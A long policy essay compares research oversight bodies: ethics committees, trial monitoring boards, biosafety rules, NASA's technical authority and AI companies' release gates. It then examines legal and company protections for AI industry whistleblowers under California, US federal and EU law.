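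The Zurich committee's advice was close to a refusal, because the experiment depended on people not knowing that they were arguing with a machine. If the committee had held a veto, it would have had to resolve the conflict between its advice and the experiment's design before the researchers posted any comments. Without one, it could express doubts without refusing anything, and the researchers could go ahead having completed a review. A university spokesperson later said that the committee's assessments were "not legally binding" and that researchers were responsible for their own work.

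The university at first stood by its approval of the study, Retraction Watch reported, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit threatened legal action. These accounts contain no evidence that university leaders pressed for the experiment. A committee with the power to veto the plan might still have approved it if its members had little experience of AI bots.

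### Monitoring boards for clinical trials

Advice works much better in large drug trials. Usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so the people running the trial may be unable to tell that the drug is killing patients. A monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians can tell, because it compares the treatment groups while the trial is running. It then recommends whether to continue. A board like this ended the trial of Remune, the AIDS drug that James Kahn studied.

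The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members, but they have careers elsewhere. They agree on most of their stopping rules before they see any results, partly because repeated checks make it more likely that a chance result will stop the trial. If a board checked the results five times and stopped the trial whenever chance alone had less than a 5% probability of producing so large a difference, it would wrongly stop about 14% of trials in which the drug had no effect. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence at early checks. Setting the rules in advance also means that a company that dislikes the result cannot easily dispute a rule it has already accepted.

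In December 2006 the board for a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's new heart drug, found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The trial had about 15,000 patients, split equally between the two groups. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap that wide would occur less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib but accepted the board's advice and abandoned the drug at once. Strong advice from a board is nearly as powerful as a veto, because a sponsor that ignored it would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees.

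A board can also take its objections to people outside the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board complained that the figure relied on outdated data. It sent the complaint to the government agencies involved as well as to the company, so AstraZeneca could not keep it private, and one of the agencies made it public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published a revised figure of 76%. The correction was small, and the public quarrel may have damaged confidence in a useful vaccine.

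### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees can veto projects, but NIH's current guidelines require them to review work with recombinant DNA and not work with unmodified microbes, which can be just as deadly. In August 2026, NIH proposed rules that would also cover toxins and unmodified microbes that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). The rules would still not apply to laboratories at institutions without NIH funding. The public could comment until October 19 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

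The proposal would improve the written record by requiring institutions to post all their accident reports on a public website and to use a standard form for the minutes of committee meetings. Outsiders now have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see accident reports made to NIH.

Other parts of the proposal would weaken the review. A single member could approve some lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, which NIH does not allow now. The committee could also relax the safety precautions for moderately dangerous microbes without asking NIH. These changes would save time on routine work, which might let the committee examine the worst risks more carefully. But a dean who wants a quick answer could pressure one member more easily than a full committee.

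### US rules on the most dangerous biological research

Stricter rules apply to experiments that could make a microbe more dangerous. The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted on July 20 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include helping a microbe spread, evade a vaccine or infect new species.

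A project that could lead to one of these outcomes may still receive federal money, but it has to pass several checks first. The lead researcher must state in writing whether it meets the definition. If it might, the researcher and a review group at the institution prepare an analysis of its risks and benefits. The group needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If a federal agency is then interested in funding the project, a single national review body studies a fuller assessment and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, but the agency makes the decision.

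The national body is independent of the university, which is its main strength. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations. But the agencies that fund the research created it, and it cannot overrule them. The university's review group is in a more awkward position because it prepares the risk assessment with the researcher whose project it is assessing.

A researcher whose first answer is "no" avoids the long review. The national body may audit at most 25% of these answers each year, so a wrong "no" has at least a 75% chance of not being audited that year. However, an institution that commits a violation can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and the government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. University leaders usually have a financial reason to keep a project going, but these penalties now also give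 them a financial reason to ask whether it is allowed.

The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar reviews. It also generally exempts work done entirely on a computer, including using software to design new biological agents, until someone plans to make one. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspect projects paused until the agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the national body. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the government planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November.

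### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review considers the harm to society that ethics committees ignore. US health officials have instructed those committees not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In 2020 a group of Stanford professors persuaded an AI institute at the university to hold back its grants until applicants had completed a second review. The institute used its power as a funder to encourage caution, unlike Apotex, which used that power to keep Olivieri quiet.

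Applicants describe the risks of their project to society and say how they will change its design to reduce them. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal that the institute wants to fund. They can recommend the grant or send the proposal back with questions. If no workable change would reduce the risks enough, the panel explains this to the researchers and informs the funder, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The funder makes the final decision.

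The review's founders, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, evaluated its first year.

| Proposals in the first year | Reviewed | Sent back at least once | Supported in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grants | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Small grants | 35 | 10 | 35 |

In 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. In a survey, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The group was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change and six expected to make one later.

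Some of these changes were much stronger than others. A team building an AI tutor agreed to assume in its design that a teacher would be in the room. Another team, developing sensors to detect stress at work, agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That promise would do little to stop an employer from misusing the sensors, but the panel judged it appropriate to the risk.

The evaluation shows that researchers will accept this kind of review, but it does not show that the review makes anyone safer. The evaluation had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied to the programme because of the review. One of the review's founders, a dean, supervised some of the participants and so stayed out of the data analysis.

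By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding. Researchers who dislike the panel's demands can still look for money elsewhere, which protects their academic freedom but means the review cannot stop a project that another sponsor is willing to fund. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme covered far more research. Every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics check, and two or more outside experts examined those that needed full screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

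Reviewing a project before it gets funding is also more useful than reviewing the finished paper. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). By the time a conference rejects a paper, the researchers have already built the system and can usually publish elsewhere.

### NASA's technical authority

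While the shuttle Columbia was still in orbit in 2003, engineers asked for photographs of its damaged wing, and managers dropped the requests. To separate technical decisions from the pressure to launch, the board that investigated the accident recommended an independent authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived the warning about Challenger's seals six times on his own.

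NASA created the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, then redesigned it the following year to work largely through the engineering departments of its field centres. The engineers there know the hardware well, and the projects they review do not control their pay. But a centre's director also wants to attract projects and keep staff employed, so the reviewers are more exposed to pressure than the investigators had intended.

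In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement. Scolese and O'Connor put their objection in writing but accepted the argument about the crew and did not try to block the launch. Discovery returned safely in July.

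This was a clear improvement on Challenger, because the person who accepted the risk had heard the objection and took public responsibility for the decision. But two of NASA's most senior reviewers still could not stop a launch that the agency's administrator wanted. Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right to accept the risk.

NASA kept the technical authority after the shuttle's last flight in 2011, and its rules still include a formal procedure for appealing a technical disagreement up to the administrator. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing considered the capsule safe to carry them. It landed without trouble. The decision suggests that NASA could still choose caution under pressure from an important contractor, but the memory of two lost shuttles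 may have mattered as much as the formal system.

### How AI companies design their release gates

AI companies give their reviewers less independence than NASA does. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, after criticism from colleagues | Staff who prepare the safety argument |
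| Who decides | Chief executive or a chosen deputy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and the foundation's safety committee | The board, and in some cases the trust | Not specified |
| How exceptions are recorded | Public notice if it adjusts safeguards because of a rival | Published changes to the policy; redactions disclosed | No public record required |

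On paper, OpenAI's advisory group has good access to evidence. It reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards before judging the remaining risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company records the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the group's chair in 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A chair with that much experience should know whom to ask for missing test results. But the post lasts only a year, so a chair who opposes a popular launch may soon need another job from the executives who wanted the launch. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

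Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to having a veto, because the chief executive cannot decide alone. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Founders are hard to intimidate, but their wealth depends on the company's success.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches certain dangerous levels of ability. An internal body must find the argument adequate before the company releases the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use. The company's framework does not make clear who sits on the body or who could overrule it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve the safety case are also responsible for launching the product.

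All three companies control their internal reviewers' budgets and careers. Each could still make its review harder to skip, for instance by having its software block anyone from offering a new model to customers until the reviewers have entered their approval. If OpenAI had done this, Mira Murati would not have had to check for herself whether a model could bypass the safety board.

### The objection that review is slow

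Review takes time, and patients or customers may suffer while they wait. Nearly all the researchers interviewed at Stanford said they would not have time to take part if the review process became more demanding.

But much of the delay comes from waiting for a meeting or a missing document, and institutions can shorten these waits without lowering their standards. In March 2020 British researchers took nine days to get from the first draft of the protocol for a large trial of Covid treatments to enrolling the first patient, including ethical approval. By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* recommends building on the more flexible methods that committees developed during the pandemic. The new US rules on dangerous biology allow a 30-day review in an emergency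 or when national security requires it.

A review body can also prepare by agreeing, before a project starts, on the evidence it will need. Preparation helped with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o.

### The objection that review becomes a formality

In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) warn that ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose a second review after the research is done. Reviewers could then check whether the researchers did what they promised, though a later review cannot undo an injury.

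Commercial ethics committees earn fees from the companies whose studies they review, so a strict committee may lose customers to a more lenient one. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office tested three of these committees by inventing a medical device company and asking them to approve a trial of a fake surgical gel. Two refused, but the third approved it.

It is harder to judge a review body by how often it refuses projects. Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, which could mean that it was too lenient or that the researchers had fixed the problems. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several of them. Fake proposals, like the one the Accountability Office used, are a better test because the tester knows the right answer. An AI company could test its reviewers with a safety report that contains a serious hidden flaw.

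### The objection that review blocks valuable work

Reviewers who fear blame may refuse too many projects. In 2007 the federal office that oversees US ethics committees objected that a project in Michigan hospitals had neither the necessary ethical approval nor the patients' consent. Doctors in the project followed a short checklist when inserting tubes into patients' veins, and the checklist had cut infections by about two thirds. The researchers stopped collecting data after the objection. The office dropped it in February 2008. The interruption could have led to deaths, although the checklist could have harmed almost nobody.

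Critics fear that the new rules on dangerous biology will do similar damage on a larger scale. Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), some scientists who support tighter regulation also worry that the policy's vague wording will make it less clear which studies are allowed. Researchers who are unsure whether the ban covers a useful experiment may not propose it, since they could lose five years of funding for a mistake.

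Adding vetoes makes this problem worse. Suppose a company plans 100 training runs, of which five are dangerous, and each reviewer would object to 60% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. A single reviewer would stop three dangerous runs and nine or ten safe ones. If three reviewers each had a veto, as the leaders in charge of OpenAI's training runs do, and judged independently, they would stop nearly all the dangerous runs but also about 26 safe ones.

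Stopping 26 safe runs would be worthwhile if a single dangerous run could kill thousands of people, but not if the worst outcome were an embarrassing chatbot. A company can let a team answer the objection and apply again, so that most safe runs are delayed rather than lost. The calculation assumes that the reviewers decide independently. If all three depend on the same chief executive for their jobs, pressure from that person could remove all three vetoes.

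## What happens to whistleblowers and what protects them

When reviewers give in to pressure, a researcher who knows about a danger can keep quiet or warn someone else. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Many report internally first, as Roger Boisjoly did when he wrote to his vice president about Challenger's seals.

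### From the manager to the public

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in California finds that a new model gives useful help with making a nerve agent, and the company plans to release it in two weeks. She can tell her manager everything, because the manager is already allowed to see the confidential results. But the manager also writes her performance review and may have promised the launch date to someone else.

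If her manager does nothing, a researcher can use the company's internal channel, usually a hotline or a compliance officer outside her team. She may be able to report anonymously, but that will not hide her identity if only four people ran the test. The people who receive her report still work for the chief executive.

The board can stop a release, but an employee who goes to it directly takes a risk. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent directors a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

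To convince a regulator, a researcher would have to share confidential results, so she needs to know whether the law lets her ignore her confidentiality agreement. Going to the press is riskier. She can usually give a general opinion in public, but publishing the results would break her contract, and few US laws would protect her. The employees who told Axios in November 2026 that they feared their companies' unreleased models did not give their names.

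The table compares California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, with a bill before the US Congress and European Union law. Each covers only certain kinds of concern.

| Does the law protect a report to... | SB 53 | Proposed federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| a manager? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| an internal channel? | Yes, and large developers must offer an anonymous one | Yes, if the recipient can investigate or act | Yes, and employers with 50 or more workers must offer one |
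| the board? | Indirectly: large developers must brief directors on reports every quarter | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned separately |
| a regulator? | Yes: the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, and members of Congress too | Yes |
| the press or public? | No | No | In some cases |

### What happened in 30 well-known cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to find out what happened to each person.

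| Outcome | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because information was missing: seventeen people certainly suffered retaliation, but the sources were inconclusive about three others. Chance can also have a large effect in a sample of 30, so the true rate among everyone on the two lists could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

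Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% last reported to an outsider. Many had therefore tried to settle the matter internally and given up. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, so a manager who responds properly to a concern may keep it internal.

These figures cannot show how risky an ordinary report is, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If 3% of those 200 become well known but only 0.5% of the other 800 do, a list of famous cases will contain six people who suffered retaliation and four who did not. The rate of retaliation on that list would be 60%, three times the true rate of 20%. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and add that their sample contains only people whose reports had some success.

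They also cite a 2010 study of 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. A larger study, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at big US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That share is even higher than in Beri and Baker's sample, but the study has a similar bias, because it includes only frauds that came to light and relies only on the employees' accounts.

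A 2010 survey of US federal employees covered more ordinary reports. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Federal employees are harder to dismiss than most private-sector employees, so the rate in companies could be higher. Even a one-in-three risk would keep many people quiet.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

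Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing researchers to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. The company's documents let it cancel the shares of anyone who refused, including vested shares, which the person had already earned. It could also exclude former employees from share sales, which might leave them unable to sell their shares because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange.

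Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement that would have kept him quiet about the company, though he had nearly $2 million in vested shares at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox revealed the agreements the following month. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause that would have allowed it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading every line, but a chief executive is responsible for knowing how his company keeps former staff quiet.

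OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. This institutional pressure may have kept people quiet for years. Nobody knows how many signed and then withheld a safety concern, because the agreements also barred signers from disclosing that the agreements existed.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information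 about a risk after other routes have failed.

Companies have gone furthest in dropping bans on criticism. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained such a ban, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. A right to publish confidential information is much harder for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when other routes for raising concerns had failed.

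Disputes about retaliation continued at OpenAI after the change. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, because a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. Most retaliation claims depend on the employer's real motive, so it matters a great deal which side has to prove what.

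### What a report could cost a researcher

Suppose the researcher in the nerve agent example earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million in shares, half of them vested. If the company fired her, she might need a year to find another job and then earn $100,000 a year less for three years. The last column of the table shows whether the proposed federal law would repay each loss if she sued and won.

| Loss after a dismissal | Amount | Would the federal bill cover it? |
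|---|---|---|
| Vested shares, if the company cancels them | $1,000,000 | Probably, as compensation |
| Unvested shares | $1,000,000 | Unclear |
| A year's salary | $400,000 | Yes, twice over |
| Lower pay afterwards | $300,000 | Probably, as compensation |
| Legal costs | $300,000 | Yes |
| Total | $3,000,000 | |

If her report carried a 30% risk of dismissal and she had no legal protection, her expected loss would be 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000. At a 5% risk, which might be more realistic for a routine report to a manager, it would be $150,000, and in either case she would gain nothing financially from being right.

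If the bill were law and she won in court, with the judge awarding everything except the unvested shares, she would receive $2.4 million, because the bill doubles her lost salary. She would receive nothing if she lost. With an even chance of winning and a 30% risk of dismissal, her expected loss would fall to $540,000. Covering unvested shares as well would reduce it to $390,000, and raising her chance of winning from 50% to 80% would then cut it to $84,000.

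In this example, making the case easier to win would help her more than adding another kind of compensation. Like earlier whistleblower laws, the federal bill requires the employee to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose going further and presuming retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. That would have helped the OpenAI executive if her objections were the kind the law covered. But it could also lead an employee who is performing poorly to file a report just before a bad review, so the employer has to be able to rebut the presumption.

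Any money would also arrive late, because under the bill a whistleblower would first have to complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court only if the department had not decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues therefore want judges to be able to order temporary relief, such as giving her the job back, once there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. A foreign researcher may not be able to wait for either the money or the temporary relief, because people on the most common US visa for skilled workers generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new employer or leave the country. The bill does not mention immigration status.

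### Who California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53's whistleblower section gives employees different rights depending on their job and what they report.

Any employee may report that the company is breaking SB 53 or making false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk when the company has done neither. Both work for organisations that campaign for stronger protection. The researcher who tested the model for nerve agent advice would probably qualify, but an engineer who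 saw the same results while fixing the company's servers might not.

The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A nerve agent could do that, but a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, probably would not meet the definition, because no single incident would be large enough. An older California law would still protect employees who reported the chatbot if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law. If they thought the chatbot was dangerous but lawful, neither law would clearly protect them.

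The high threshold is meant to exclude ordinary disagreements over product design, which could become retaliation cases if the law protected every complaint about a model's behaviour. But California could have set a lower threshold. New York's general labour law protects private employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and it has no 50-death threshold.

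Protection for contractors is uncertain. AI companies use many of them, and Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers some. Legislators removed protection for outside evaluators shortly before passing the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An evaluator who finds a serious danger may therefore have to keep quiet under a confidentiality agreement, even though evaluators depend less on a launch than the developer's own staff do.

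The nearest thing to a test case in California involves a firing before SB 53 took effect. Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, resisted it. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

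Kim's lawyers argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Kim complained about risk, but California employees have stronger protection when they complain about illegality than about lawful dangers. That seems to be why the lawyers connect the risk to unlawful acts. A court has not yet decided whether that connection is close enough.

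Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports. A low number of reports could mean that companies were behaving well or that employees were afraid to report.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors of any company, not just the largest AI developers. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. Companies could not use a contract to take these rights away or force a dispute into private arbitration.

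Sayidali and colleagues test the idea on the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government agency, because the danger might not have involved any violation. The bill probably would have protected the employee, unless OpenAI could show that it had already responded appropriately.

That condition is the bill's most disputed phrase. Gitau and colleagues want to delete it because employees would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, and a company could cite any response as a defence. There is a reasonable argument for keeping it, since a company that has found a danger and is fixing it has arguably done nothing worth reporting. But employees often cannot see what other departments are doing, and they should not lose protection because of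 a fix they weren't told about. The bill reduces this problem by protecting anyone who "reasonably believes" that the company has failed to respond.

It also leaves out violations of state law, so a researcher who told a federal agency that her company was breaking SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection. It covers outside evaluators only if the company pays them. Narrow definitions also caused trouble under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at companies listed on a stock exchange. The Labor Department read the law so strictly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed. Many of those employees had worked for a subsidiary that was not itself listed, a gap Congress addressed by amending the law in 2010.

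The Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month the bill's sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had not become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress were also considering three broader bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. So California's protections would probably survive if one of them passed.

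Some AI employees already have federal protection under laws not written for AI. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report that the company has misled investors, which could include false claims about safety tests. Another federal law protects people who work for government contractors and report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law covers defence contractors, and the Senate voted in May 2026 to extend it from "an employee" to "a protected individual" (congress.wiki, 2026). A researcher at a company that sells AI to the government may therefore be better protected than one who finds the same flaw at a company that doesn't.

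### European Union law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive extends protection beyond employees to contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and colleagues who help someone make a report. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. If an employer takes action against a worker who made a report, it must prove that it acted for another reason.

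The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker may go public if the authorities have not acted in time, or if the worker has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. If the researcher with the nerve agent results worked in Paris, the danger from a launch two weeks away might well count as imminent.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers reports about breaches of certain European laws, rather than about danger in general. Since August 2, 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A developer that ignores a severe risk is probably also breaking the AI Act, so the gap in protection for people who report dangers that break no law is smaller than in California.

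Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. The office can investigate a model sold in Europe even if its developer is based elsewhere. But if an American company dismissed an employee in San Francisco, the employee probably couldn't use European law against it. Enforcement has been uneven in Europe too. In March 2025 the EU's highest court fined five countries, including Germany, for failing to put the EU's whistleblower directive into national law on time. No prominent case about an AI developer has yet tested the directive.

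### Companies' own channels

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. Employees can raise concerns with a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy recognises their right to go to government agencies. The company's *Preparedness Framework* tells employees to use the same policy if they think OpenAI is breaking its own safety rules.

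Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised staff a way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously if the company broke the policy. Reports about that officer go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders can check this last promise most easily, because a former employee who received a clause that broke it could now say so.

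Publishing a whistleblowing policy is useful because employees can quote it and a court can compare it with what the company did. But a policy is weak evidence that employees use the reporting channel it describes or that anyone acts on their reports. Boeing's certifying employees, for example, had ways to report undue pressure, but many feared the consequences of reporting it. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety reports it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to a change.

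SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Monthly updates make it harder for managers to lose a report, as NASA's managers did with Thiokol's objection, but they are too slow when a launch is two weeks away.

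### Rewards

Under an American programme created in 2010, people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker recommend a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage, because AI researchers who report wrongdoing may give up unusually well-paid careers. Financial motives played a part in only 27% of the cases they studied, but only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a procedure that could have paid them. Dyck and his colleagues provide better evidence that rewards encourage reporting. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often rewards people who report false bills to the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain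 the whole gap.

Rewards could also make people behave worse. An employee might wait for a violation to grow, because a larger penalty would bring a larger reward. Others might stop seeing reporting as a moral duty, although Beri and Baker found that experiments on this have had conflicting results.

A bigger practical difficulty for AI safety is that a percentage reward needs a penalty, and conduct that is dangerous but lawful carries none. Even when a company breaks SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, less than the $390,000 that the researcher in the example stands to lose under a fairly generous federal law. The proposed federal law offers no rewards at all. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually adds them when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not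 yet done for AI.

### Anonymity, false alarms and trade secrets

Only four of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. The sample probably understates how often whistleblowers want anonymity, because anonymous people are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker recommend allowing anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. But an investigator needs to be able to ask questions, and an employer who does not officially know who made a report can more easily deny retaliating. Some people therefore report openly, hoping that publicity will protect them.

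Companies reasonably worry about false alarms. A mistaken public claim that a model can help make weapons could ruin a launch and frighten many people, and a correction would get less attention. A mistaken report to a regulator does much less harm, because the regulator can check it privately. Laws usually protect an employee who had good reason to believe the report, even if it was wrong. If they protected only correct reports, a researcher would have to be certain before saying anything, as Thiokol's engineers effectively had to be.

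Checking whistleblowers' tips takes staff and expertise. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30–50 employees review these tips, which would mean at least 500 per employee each year. An AI regulator would get fewer tips, but it would need people who can judge whether a test result is alarming. Ganz and Koch report a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, in which every respondent at a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people responded, so the survey points to a problem but gives little indication of its size.

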